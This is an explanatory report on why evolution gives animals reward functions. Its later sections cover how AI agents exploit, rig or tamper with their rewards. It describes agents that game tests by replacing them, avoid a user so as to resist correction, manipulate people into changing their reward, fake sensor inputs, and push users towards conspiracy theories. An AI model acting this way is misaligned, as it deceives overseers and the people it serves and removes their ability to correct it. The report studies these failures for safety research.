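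The economists' models treat evolution as a designer and the individual as its agent. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare the two to the owner and the manager of a firm. The owner cannot follow the manager's daily decisions, but can write a contract that makes the manager want high profits. An animal has information its genes lack, such as where food is this week. Its genes reflect things it could hardly learn alone, such as how a balanced diet affects reproduction over many lives. A reward function can build in a preference for a balanced diet and leave the animal to find the food.

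The designer is a metaphor for natural selection. Individuals inherit slightly different reward functions, and the functions that lead to more offspring become more common. Economists call the reward function in these models a "utility function".

### Why offspring alone make a poor reward

Since selection favours animals that leave more offspring, the simplest reward function would score every outcome by the number of offspring it produced. Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that an animal with this reward would have too little evidence to learn from, because it has only a few offspring in its life.

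Robson and Robalino illustrate the problem with two options, each of which produces either one or two offspring. The probability of two is 2/3 for option A and 1/3 for option B. An animal that learns from offspring tries each option once and commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie. It commits to B, the worse option, one time in three. After the trial it averages about 1.56 offspring per round, compared with 1.67 for an animal born with a preference for A. If that difference held in every generation, the line with the inborn preference would double in size relative to the other in about ten generations.

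More trials would reduce the error rate only slowly. By the same arithmetic, an animal that tried each option three times would still choose wrongly 21 percent of the time, and one that tried each ten times would still be wrong about 6 percent of the time. Ten trials of each option would take twenty rounds of reproduction, and few animals could use that many to learn which option is better.

Meals are much more frequent than births, so an animal can learn quickly which of two places has better food. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, builds a model on this difference. An animal repeatedly chooses between two gambles, such as two feeding sites. It does not know how much food either site tends to yield, and its ancestors never visited them. But a given amount of food has led to offspring at the same average rate for many generations, and the animal's inherited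 reward for a meal equals this rate.

The animal then needs only to alternate between the sites, track how much more total reward one has given than the other, and stay with the site that has given more once the difference passes a set threshold. Robson proves that with enough repetitions this rule yields the highest possible expected number of offspring, whatever the sites are like. He also proves that any rule which always achieves this must choose as if it used the same reward function.

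The exact shape of the reward function matters. As an invented example, suppose the offspring rate is the square root of the food eaten per visit. One site always gives 4 units of food, and the other gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. The variable site gives more food on average (5 units against 4) but a lower average offspring rate (about 1.58 against 2), so an animal whose reward was simply the amount of food would choose the site that led to fewer offspring.

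Robson also suggests that a reward function reduces the number of instructions the genes must contain. Specifying the better choice for every pair of 100 foods would take 4,950 instructions, whereas a reward function needs only 100 scores and a way to compare them. He compares these scores to those of the chess program Deep Blue, which could not search to the end of a game and so rated positions by features such as the pieces left on the board, which relate to victory roughly as food relates to offspring.

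This model supports combining a fixed reward function with learned values. The animal learns everything it knows about the sites, but the reward it gets from a meal is built in. This works only if the link between food and offspring stays the same for much longer than the link between sites and food.

### Rewards that correct an agent's mistakes

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, give another reason to reward food. They show that if an animal fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, a reward for offspring alone would work better than one that also counted eating and sex. In their account, the extra rewards make up for errors in the animal's understanding.

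In their model, an agent can accept or reject an option, such as a risky chance to eat. Each choice has some probability of success, meaning that the agent survives to reproduce. The agent receives imperfect evidence about both probabilities and turns it into two estimates. Success has a reward of 1, failure has a reward of 0, and the act of accepting has its own reward, *y*. The agent accepts if:

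*y* + estimated chance if it accepts − estimated chance if it rejects > 0

If *y* is zero, the agent cares only about success. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that zero is best only if the two true chances are equal on average in the cases where the agent judges them equal. Otherwise, selection favours a positive or negative *y* that corrects the error.

In one of their examples, rejecting the option leads to success one time in three, but the agent's estimate of this chance is a random number between 0 and 1. The agent knows the chance of success from accepting, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. When the two chances look equal to the agent, accepting succeeds half the time on average and rejecting only a third of the time, so the agent should lean towards accepting. The best value of the extra reward, *y*, is 1/3. These numbers imply that the agent succeeds 50 percent of the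 time without the extra reward and 52.5 percent with it, while an agent with perfect information would succeed 55.6 percent of the time.

The result depends on requiring the agent to use one rule to interpret all its evidence, however reliable each piece is. An agent that interpreted every signal correctly would need no extra reward. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule is unrealistic, but argue that any brain's methods must be coarse compared with the variety of situations it meets. Selection can easily make an animal like carrots slightly more, but it would be far harder to build in knowledge of how vitamin A affects health and, through health, reproduction.

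Samuelson and Swinkels's model also implies that a reward should be strongest where the agent's own judgment is least informative. They suggest this is why the urge to blink soon becomes irresistible, since a person is unlikely to have good evidence that not blinking is a good idea. Conversely, something essential to fitness may need no reward of its own if the agent already understands what it leads to. For example, courtship need not be rewarding to an animal that enjoys sex and knows how to get it.

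The correction in their model depends on the agent's mistakes in close decisions, so it can be the opposite of what the agent's average error would suggest. An agent that usually overrates food may still need a reward for eating if it underrates food in close decisions. Knowing only how valuable each food was to an animal's ancestors is therefore not enough to work out how rewarding that food should be.

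The same reasoning explains how a fixed reward function can appear to change. An animal may have good evidence that a hunting trip is dangerous but poor evidence that it can safely refuse the meat in front of it, because a famine could follow many years of plenty. With a single reward for meat, the animal would go on too many dangerous hunts if the reward were strong and be too willing to leave meat uneaten if it were weak. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can do better by adding a penalty for leaving visible food uneaten, which makes the animal want meat more when it is present. Someone who hides the cashews before dinner is avoiding the same penalty. The reward function stays fixed, with the sight of food as one of its inputs.

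A correction suited to an ignorant agent can also harm a well-informed one. If people's understanding of nutrition improves faster than their tastes can evolve, the old reward keeps pushing them towards food they correctly judge to be bad for them.

### Combining inherited and local evidence

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) asks why people value food for itself and not just for the offspring it helps them produce. The agent in their model reasons correctly about its own evidence but does not know what its ancestors' experience showed.

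Fitness in their model depends on the agent's action and on a hidden state of the world. Two signals carry information about the state. The inherited signal reflects conditions that stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the energy content of fatty food. The local signal reflects conditions the agent encounters in its own life, such as the position of its prey. Selection shapes the reward function using the inherited signal, and the agent then uses the local signal to choose an action.

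Rayo and Robson consider two simpler designs and reject both as unrealistic. In the first, the agent is born knowing the inherited information and cares only about offspring. No one is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, although mates with compatible immune systems appear to smell good. In the second, the reward function specifies the right action for every possible local signal, which would make the agent an automaton with an enormous list of instructions.

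They prove that a simple reward function can still lead the agent to the choice it would make with both signals:

reward = offspring + a bonus for the action

The bonus depends only on the action and on inherited information, so genes can specify it in advance, whatever the agent later finds. The proof assumes, among other things, that a higher value of the hidden state makes more of every action worthwhile, and that doing more of one action does not make another less useful.

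An example with invented numbers shows how the bonus works. Suppose that an animal's fitness falls with the square of the difference between the fat it eats and the right amount. Ancestral experience suggests 10 units, the animal's own evidence suggests 4, and the ancestral experience deserves three times as much weight. The best choice is then 8.5 units, but an animal that cared only about offspring would follow its own evidence and eat 4. Adding a penalty of three times the squared difference from 10 to the reward function leads the animal to eat 8.5 instead. If its own evidence had suggested 12, the same penalty would have led it to eat 10.5, which is again the best choice.

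The penalty should be larger the more reliable the ancestral experience is relative to the animal's own evidence. If the two were weighted equally, the penalty would be the squared difference from 10, and the animal with evidence for 4 units would eat 7.

The example also shows how rigid an inherited term can make behavior. Suppose fat becomes plentiful, the right amount falls to 2 units, and the animal's own evidence shows this clearly. With the larger penalty, the animal still eats 8 units. The inherited term improved its choices under the old conditions, but now keeps it far from the right amount no matter how good its own evidence is.

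Rayo and Robson cite the "demographic transition", the fall in birth rates as incomes rose, as strong evidence that people value things other than offspring. They restrict their theory to things that people want as ends in themselves and treat money as a means to those ends. Their model therefore leaves open whether something that starts as a means can become an acquired reward.

### Objections to the evolutionary story

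Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, argues that Robson assumes much of what he sets out to explain. Robson's account of the feeding-site problem shows that an animal with the right reward function and the right learning rule would do well. But it assumes the animal already has both, so it does not explain how a reward function first appeared. Vromen thinks it better explains why intelligence is useful to an animal that already has rewards.

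This objection is right about origins, but it is weaker against the comparison between possible reward functions. If one animal that can learn is rewarded by food and another only by offspring, the second is still at a disadvantage because it has few births.

Vromen also doubts that early animals could follow Robson's rule, because they would have to keep an accurate running total while attending to other things. A simpler animal might return to a site after a satisfying meal and switch after a poor one. It could go on switching forever, even with the ideal reward function. The best reward for an animal therefore depends on how it learns, a point central to the optimal reward framework of Singh and colleagues (see the section on reward search).

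Some animals come close to the ideal. Robson cites an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two sources of food with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to gain information, and came within 5 percent of the highest possible payoff. They could have done this without remembering every meal, since the learning rule introduced earlier in this report stores only one number for each option. But their success does not show that their ancestors evolved rewards by solving this particular problem, and Vromen complains that Robson offers no historical evidence that they did.

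Vromen's most important objection is that Robson compares only two designs, an animal with a fixed response to everything and an animal with fixed rewards and an unrestricted ability to learn. Evolutionary psychologists propose a third, a set of specialised mechanisms that learn some things easily and others with difficulty. These mechanisms can produce new desires as well as new beliefs, so an animal's preferences can change during its life. Vromen thinks the evidence favours this design for humans. If he is right, a model that lets beliefs change but keeps all rewards fixed leaves out these changes in preferences.

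A later model allows the reward function to change somewhat. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) assume that the brain can produce rewards only within a certain range and confuses options whose rewards are nearly equal. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and an agent cannot notice differences smaller than 0.05. If the scale has to cover outcomes from 0 to 100, the agent cannot distinguish outcomes less than 5 units apart. If the agent's early life has narrowed the likely outcomes to between 60 and 80, stretching the scale over that range lets it notice a difference of 1 unit.

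In the model, selection therefore favours a reward function that adjusts to how well the agent did earlier. But an agent that foresaw the adjustment might not try to reach a better position, since it would expect to feel no better there. Robson and Samuelson conclude that the agent should not anticipate the adjustment. They suggest that this explains why people expect to be much happier in California, although those who live there are no happier than other people.

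Two agents with different histories would then get different rewards from the same outcome, as in an adaptable reward function. But evolution specifies how each history changes the scale, and experience supplies only the reference point. This adaptation is more limited than learning to value something new.

### When learning beats an inborn preference

Environmental change can favour learning, as behavioural ecologists have long expected, but it can also work against it. An inherited food preference will often be wrong if the good food changes from one generation to the next, but anything an animal learns will soon be out of date if the good food changes from one meal to the next. David Stephens separated these effects in a 1991 model, in which learning is most beneficial when conditions differ between generations but stay steady within a lifetime. Dunlap and Stephens (2016), in *Reliability,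 uncertainty, and costs in the evolution of animal learning*, describe these opposing effects as a logical paradox.

*Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009) uses two quantities to predict which strategy will evolve: the fixity of the best action (how consistently the same action is best across generations) and the reliability of experience (how well an individual's experience indicates the best action). *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference* (Dunlap and Stephens, 2009) tests this prediction in selection experiments on fruit flies (see the section on animal experiments).

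This example, made up for this report, shows how the two quantities interact. An animal eats 100 meals in its life and chooses between two foods, only one of which is nutritious where it lives. Food A is the nutritious one with probability *q*, which measures fixity. We score each strategy by its share of nutritious meals.

- An animal with a fixed taste for A always eats A and scores *q*.
- A learner with no inborn preference samples at random for 20 meals, half of which are good. It then chooses correctly 95 percent of the time, so its total is 10 + 76 good meals, a score of 0.86.
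- A learner with an inborn preference starts with 20 meals of A and then follows the evidence with the same accuracy. It scores 0.76 + 0.2*q*.

| Chance that A is the good food | Fixed taste for A | Learner with no preference | Learner that starts with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.958 |

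The learner that starts with A does best when *q* is between 0.5 and 0.95. Even a weak inherited hint improves its early meals, and later evidence corrects the hint if it is wrong. Comparing the first two strategies shows that learning stops being useful when *q* passes 0.86, but only for an animal that starts with no preference.

The upper limit is 0.95 because that is the accuracy of the evidence. If *q* is 0.99 and an animal's experience favours B, there is still an 84 percent chance that A is the good food, so the animal would do better to ignore what it has learned. At a *q* of 0.95, the same experience would make A and B equally likely to be the good food, and below that the animal would do better to follow the evidence. Changing the length of the sampling period would change the scores but not this limit.

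The example makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that both learners reach the same final accuracy, although an animal that strongly expects A to be good may take longer to accept that it is not. It also assumes that mistakes do little harm. If a single meal of the wrong food were fatal, the 20 meals of sampling would do far more harm than the table shows.

The example assumes that the learner can tell a good meal from a bad one. The argument from Hume implies that it cannot have learned that standard from experience alone. The learner with "no preference" has no built-in taste for either food, but still has a built-in reward for nourishment. The 95 percent accuracy depends on how well that reward tracks the food's effect on fitness.

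### How much learning evolves in simulations

Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, used a computer search to find the best amount of learning. Their simulated agents estimated the value of foods made from several ingredients, some nourishing and some poisonous. The ingredients' values switched at random between two sets during an agent's life. After each food, the agent received the food's true value plus random noise, and a learning rule updated the agent's estimates.

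A genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, adjusted the learning rule. In each generation it kept the best 10 percent of agents and replaced the rest with slightly altered copies of the ones it kept. Agents started life with estimates halfway between the two sets of values. The learning rate, which controls how much each experience changes an estimate, could evolve to zero.

The learning rate depended on three features of the environment. It rose as the two sets of values became more different, because the agents' starting estimates were then further from the truth. It fell as the feedback became noisier. When the sets were similar and the feedback was very noisy, it fell to about zero, because agents that kept their inherited estimates made smaller errors than agents that followed misleading feedback. The learning rate also rose and then fell as switches became more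 frequent, since slow learning was accurate enough when switches were rare, and agents did best to stay near the average of the two sets when switches were very frequent.

Giannakakis and colleagues let the form of the learning rule evolve. When agents had to predict a food's value, almost the same rule evolved each time, essentially the Rescorla–Wagner rule described earlier. When the agents had to decide whether to eat the food instead, a noticeably different rule evolved, so even a small change in the task can change what kind of learning is best.

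In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, Kozielska and Weissing (2024) simulated an environment that changed between generations instead. Each of their 1,000 individuals could spend the first part of life learning about foods and the rest foraging, so more learning left less time to eat. Learning was less likely to evolve when the environment stayed nearly constant, or when lives were too short to make up for the lost foraging time. Both results fit the two-food example, where the 20 sampling meals would be a much larger share of a shorter life.

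Once learning had evolved, however, the frequency and size of environmental changes had little effect on the learning rate or the length of the learning period. This result seems to conflict with the earlier simulation because the two studied different kinds of change. In Kozielska and Weissing's model, the environment stayed the same throughout each individual's life, so a learner faced much the same task whether the last change had come one generation ago or a hundred. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, warn that the meaning of "change" varies markedly between models.

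Even accurate information about the present can be a disadvantage when conditions fluctuate. In simulations from *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments*, agents that best predicted the immediate results of their actions sometimes lost to less accurate competitors. The accurate agents adapted too closely to current conditions and drifted away from what worked best in the long run. An inherited preference can protect an animal from this mistake because a few unusual seasons do not change the preference.

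In these simulations, learners find out which foods are good from feedback supplied from outside. Kozielska and Weissing's learners receive the true quality of each food, and those of Giannakakis and colleagues receive the true value with noise. A real animal has to compute that feedback with its own reward function. The results therefore apply directly to learned values, but only by analogy to acquired rewards. By that analogy, an animal should acquire a reward for a flavour if what the flavour indicates about food varies between generations, stays steady within a lifetime, and is clear from another reward the animal already has.

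An agent must also interpret the scores it learns. Giannakakis and colleagues gave some of their agents bodies and let them move around in search of food. One part of each agent's network learned to score the ingredients, while another part, which evolved but did not learn, controlled movement. One agent learned to give nourishing ingredients low scores and poisonous ones high scores. It still ate well, because its movement controller had evolved to approach food with low scores.

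## What can go wrong when an agent learns or edits its own reward

In the previous section's models, a built-in reward works better wherever its link to fitness stays stable. That link usually holds only over a limited range of situations, and an agent that learns well will eventually encounter situations outside that range. Letting the agent revise its reward function could restore the link, but it also gives the agent some control over how much reward it receives.

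### How a good learner exploits a fixed reward

Suppose an animal's health depends on the amount it eats, *x*, as 10*x* − *x*², while its reward is *x*. Health peaks at 25 when the animal eats five units of food and falls to zero at ten. This reward works well if the animal can never find more than five units, but a more skilful forager with the same reward would eat ten units if it found them, reducing its health to zero.

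Goodhart's law, a rule of thumb from economics, holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports similar results in experiments across many environments and reward functions. As agents optimised an imperfect reward, they often improved at the true task up to a critical point and then got worse. In a well-known example, a program learning to play a boat-racing game got a high score without finishing the course. *Reward Function Design* describes a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests, and can get those points by replacing the tests with ones that always pass.

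Developers who train a language model on people's ratings often penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, hoping to stop before the critical point. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that whether this works depends on the errors in the learned reward. If huge errors are extremely rare, relaxing the penalty can make the model as useful as one likes. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), an extremely high score probably reflects one huge error, and some policies get unlimited reward but are no more useful than the original model.

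The natural way to handle exploits is to let people correct the reward function whenever the agent finds a new one. The agent then has to learn its reward while pursuing it.

### Learning a reward or choosing one

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give the formal case against this arrangement. They define a *history* as the complete list of an agent's actions and observations, and a reward function as a rule that gives each history a number. A *learning process* takes a history *h* and gives each candidate reward function *R* a probability, P(*R* | *h*). The agent scores a history by the reward functions that the history itself supports:

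score of *h* = sum over all *R* of P(*R* | *h*) × *R*(*h*)

The agent's actions are part of *h*, so they affect both terms. The agent can raise its score either by doing well on a reward function or by steering the process towards one that is easy to satisfy.

In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Either parent's answer determines which career the child will find rewarding. The banking reward is easier to earn, so it is set at 10 and the medicine reward at 1. Whether the child is really learning anything depends on how the parents would answer.

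- **The parents always agree.** Asking either of them reveals a fact that was settled beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process *uninfluenceable*: the environment determines the right reward function, and the agent's history only provides evidence about the environment.
- **The mother will say banker and the father doctor, and the child knows this.** The child picks a career by picking a parent. The process is *riggable*, because the reward function the child can expect to end up with depends on what the child does. In an *unriggable* process, this expectation is the same for every policy.
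- **Each parent answers independently, with even odds.** The process is unriggable, since both parents offer the same odds. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the right career still depends on whom the child asks. No fact about the world settles it, so the process is not uninfluenceable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent cannot expect genuine evidence to shift its beliefs in a direction it chose beforehand. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. Given a large enough set of possible environments, they can construct, for any unriggable process, an uninfluenceable one that gives the same expected reward function after every history. An agent behaves the same way under both processes, so the construction does not improve bad behaviour.

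Unriggable processes still allow some bad behaviour. In one example, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it gets one if its opponent wins instead. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white victory is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The agent still swaps, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

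An example made up for this report shows how strong the incentive to rig the answer can be. An agent must ask which of two tasks it should value. One task gives a reward of 1, the other gives 10, and the two answers are equally likely.

- Asking honestly yields 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 on average.
- Pushing the answer towards the second task, at a cost of 1, yields 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent would accept any penalty up to 4.5 to influence the answer. Half the time it then does the wrong task but still scores well by its own measure.

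Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point available from the father's answer. Yet asking her is the worse action under both the banker and the doctor reward functions. An agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, but every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions, such as swapping or rescaling them.

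The experimenters tested the career example on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a parent on either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent used the process described above. A "counterfactual" agent instead used the answer it would have heard if it had gone straight to the mother, whatever it actually did. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as correct.

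| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its own score | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, even odds | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always in agreement | Ask the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

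When both parents would say doctor, the ordinary agent avoided asking because an answer would have replaced a 50% chance of a reward of 10 with a certain reward of 1. These very simple agents found the strategy by repeating the episode many times, without understanding what they were doing. An animal has only one childhood, so it would need foresight or an inherited tendency to do the same.

Armstrong and colleagues compare the counterfactual method to telling an agent to maximise whatever reward someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have held. The method requires designers to settle in advance what counts as evidence, including what "asking" and "parent" mean, which is the symbol grounding problem again. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost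 any learning process that people can modify while it is running to be riggable.

This is another reason for a built-in core. The vitamin-deficient animal described earlier learns to want a flavour, but it has no control over whether the food improves its bodily state. That improvement is a check on what the animal learns to want, and the gosling's imprinting has no such check.

### When an agent tampers with its reward or protects it

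An agent might also change the reward process directly. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs, and examines which kinds of agent have an incentive to do either.

In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially pays for rocks. It switches to diamonds if the agent visits a user, and the agent can also step on certain squares to change the settings itself. Four designs behave differently:

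- An agent that maximises whatever reward it will receive changes the settings so that both objects pay, then collects both.
- An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a new one would change its behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.
- An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, but plans as if that function will always guide it, neither avoids the user nor touches the settings. The user corrects it, and it collects diamonds.
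- An agent that treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact visits the user as soon as possible, provided it knows that the user is reliable.

An agent can therefore resist correction without wanting extra reward. If it cares about rocks and predicts that visiting the user will make it stop collecting them, it has a reason to stay away. The agent that ignores future changes has no such reason, but it also would not protect a good reward function from accidental changes. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between these designs depends on which danger matters more.

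The analysis uses causal diagrams, which can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that an agent has one. It also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the reward function, an agent might adopt a more cooperative one to win their trust.

An agent that tries to learn the user's wishes never observes the true reward, so the designer has to specify how the user's words and actions relate to that reward. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force, since it has an incentive to get more information.

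*Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* proposes an agent that maximises its expected score across all the reward functions it might end up with. The agent accepts correction but, as the paper acknowledges, also has an incentive to manipulate people into changing its reward function. One suggested remedy is a penalty for ending up with a reward function that yields higher scores. In the calculation above, a penalty of 9 on the second task would make the reward for both tasks 1, so the agent would gain nothing by manipulating people. But the designer would need to know in advance how much reward a capable agent could get from each task.

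Tampering with the inputs to the reward function needs a different solution. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a fault in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. One remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which it needs to keep accurate in order to plan. Byrnes's account of the hidden spider works similarly. The remedy fails if the reward function misreads the agent's beliefs, which may happen if further learning changes how the agent represents them.

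### When the reward belongs to a person who can change

When an AI system tries to satisfy a person's preferences, its actions can change those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the person's reward function depend on their "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions.

In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates the first one and scores it at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If the AI maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each based on his preferences at the time, it will show him the theories whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

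Judging everything by the person's original preferences does not solve the problem. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would dislike the life if he became one. An AI that serves his original preferences will push him to become a poet and keep him one, even though his new preferences assign that life a reward of −10 per step. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first interacts with him, it will keep him one, even if he later starts to change his mind.

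Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards that such an AI could use.

| What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward as the person feels it at each moment | It converts Bob |
| Reward judged by the person's final preferences | It converts Bob even sooner, because his first objection no longer counts |
| Reward judged by the person's initial preferences | It locks those preferences in, or makes Derek miserable |
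| Reward judged by the preferences the person would have had without the AI | It cannot help the person improve on them, and may still push Derek |
| Reward at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Often it can do nothing |
| Reward at the next moment only | It may offer clickbait, which pays at once and destroys trust later |
| Reward judged by preferences the designer considers correct | The designer must make a moral judgment, and the AI may still push the person away from those preferences |
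| The best policy among those that every possible version of the person finds at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues use deliberately simple examples, which show that each standard can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assume that the AI knows all the possible preferences and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. Neither is true in practice, but dropping these assumptions would make the choice harder.

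The scores alone are not enough to tell corruption from education. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's example could be retold so that the influence seems desirable. Someone who hates classical music until repeated listening teaches them to love it might assign the same scores. Judging whether a change in reward is an improvement requires a standard from outside the process of change.

### Updating desires too much or too little

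Byrnes describes a related dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. In his account, the reward function stays fixed while the agent's desires change. These desires are learned judgments of which plans are good, and correspond roughly to a value function. Every update brings them closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. In what Byrnes calls over-sculpting, an agent whose reward depends on positive feedback from people may eventually learn to want the feedback itself, and threaten those people's families to get it.

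Stopping the updates early would preserve desires that had not yet adapted to the errors, but it would cause other problems, which Byrnes calls under-sculpting. One is that the result depends on which desires the agent happened to acquire first, and perhaps even on random details of its training. He considers this path-dependence a minor danger. He worries more about the agent having to apply a vague concept such as "human flourishing" to a situation unlike any it has met. People in that position can keep consulting their innate reactions, which an AI would lack.

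A commenter replies that language models already reason well about some unusual moral cases, using what they have learned from human culture. Byrnes answers that the internet is full of science fiction, so even strange cases may be familiar to the models. Their performance on such cases is therefore weak evidence of how well they would reason about new ones.

Switching off learning after a fixed time may also preserve the wrong desire. People get annoyed when they catch someone misleading them, so a learner would probably acquire "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people". Byrnes thinks only selective limits on updating could work. He suggests that human compassion is limited in this way, so that experience changes it when other people are present but doesn't weaken it when harming an absent person goes unpunished. The same commenter objects that for most of history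 people lived beside slaves and felt little compassion for them. Byrnes's mechanism might explain how compassion persists, but not who receives it.

Agents can also restrict their own updates by avoiding experiences that would change their desires. Byrnes, for example, has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. His *Reward Function Design* describes people who go further and, in effect, edit their reward function to match their learned values. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and some people addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects.

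Most people would approve of these choices, but Byrnes asks the reader to view them as the reward function's designer would. An agent that edits its reward to suit its current desires is hard to predict, and it may be protecting a desire the designer wanted to correct.

These cases also show a limit of the rigging argument. An agent that maximised whatever reward it would later have should welcome an addictive drug, since the drug gives a large reward for little effort. Someone who takes naltrexone gives up that reward. That person is more like an agent that judges the future by its present reward function and protects that function, except that the person protects learned values against the reward. Byrnes expects capable AI systems to protect their desires by default, but he notes that the tendency is not universal, since people often welcome changes in what they want as they grow older.

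### Whether homeostatic rewards avoid these problems

Beren Millidge, who works on AI and neuroscience, argues for making rewards more changeable. *Preventing Goodheart with homeostatic rewards* (2022) describes drives such as hunger, where each success makes the next less rewarding. An agent with several such drives will switch goals before it pursues any one goal to an extreme.

In the food example at the start of this section, a homeostatic reward with its setpoint at five units would stop the skilled forager at the healthiest amount. Even if the setpoint were wrongly set at eight, the animal would stop there with a health of 16, whereas a constant reward for food would push it past ten units. The feedback limits the damage from a mistake in the reward function, but someone still has to choose a reasonable setpoint. Millidge acknowledges that evolution's settings are poorly suited to today's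 rich and plentiful food, as obesity shows.

In his April 2023 essay, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, Millidge makes the larger claim that such rewards can also be corrected. In animals, a few simple circuits in the hypothalamus redirect a large and complex brain many times a day, and the animal rarely resists. Millidge concludes that designers could build similar controls into an AI and use them to update its reward function if that function turned out to be wrong.

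Adapting a reward to current needs requires an agent that can change its behaviour as soon as the reward changes, without relearning everything. Millidge proposes that the agent learn a separate value function for each basic reward and add them, weighted by its current needs. Suppose a place has a value of 6 for food and 2 for water. If food has a weight of 1 and water 0, the place is worth 6. If the agent becomes thirsty and the weights change to 0.2 and 1, the value immediately becomes 3.2. The sum is exact only if the agent's behaviour stays the same. Mixing behaviours can also go wrong. One reader gives the example of a driver who averages a left turn and a right turn and goes straight ahead.

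The rigging result does not apply to one part of Millidge's proposal, the homeostatic drive with a known rule, because there is only one candidate reward function and the agent has nothing to learn about it. As Millidge says in a footnote, such a reward can be rewritten as a fixed function of the agent's whole history, and the safety comes from the negative feedback. This part of the proposal is therefore a case for a better fixed reward function.

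One could instead describe hunger and fullness as two different reward functions that a rat switches between by eating. The process would then count as riggable, although only the description of the rat has changed. Armstrong and colleagues accept that whether an agent's learning process is riggable cannot be determined from its overall scoring of histories. The label "riggable" matters when the reward is supposed to track some independent fact, such as what a designer wants.

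Correction by an outside controller is more vulnerable because it lets people modify the reward while the agent is running. Bounding the rewards reduces the agent's incentive to rig this process but may not remove it. If the two tasks in the earlier calculation have ceilings of 1 and 10, the agent still gets more by manipulating the answer (9) than by asking honestly (5.5). If the second ceiling falls to 2, manipulation yields 1 and honest asking yields 1.5, so the agent asks honestly. Limits on reward therefore help when they make the difference between the payoffs small relative to the cost of manipulation.

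An agent might also create needs to earn reward by satisfying them. Under Keramati and Gutkin's rule, it gains nothing overall by doing this. A rat that raises its need for food from zero to 0.8 loses 0.64, then gains 0.64 when it eats enough to return to zero. But if an agent could move its own setpoint, and the rule did not subtract the resulting loss, the agent could collect 0.64 each time it returned to the setpoint. Its total reward could then grow without limit, even though each reward is bounded.

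One of Millidge's readers argues that, in theory, even agents that aim only for "enough" may tend to seek power. Another says that adjustable goals are useful only while someone other than the agent controls the adjustments. Millidge notes that an agent with shifting preferences can lose money by selling something when it has had enough and buying it back at a higher price when it wants more, although the delay between the two limits its losses.

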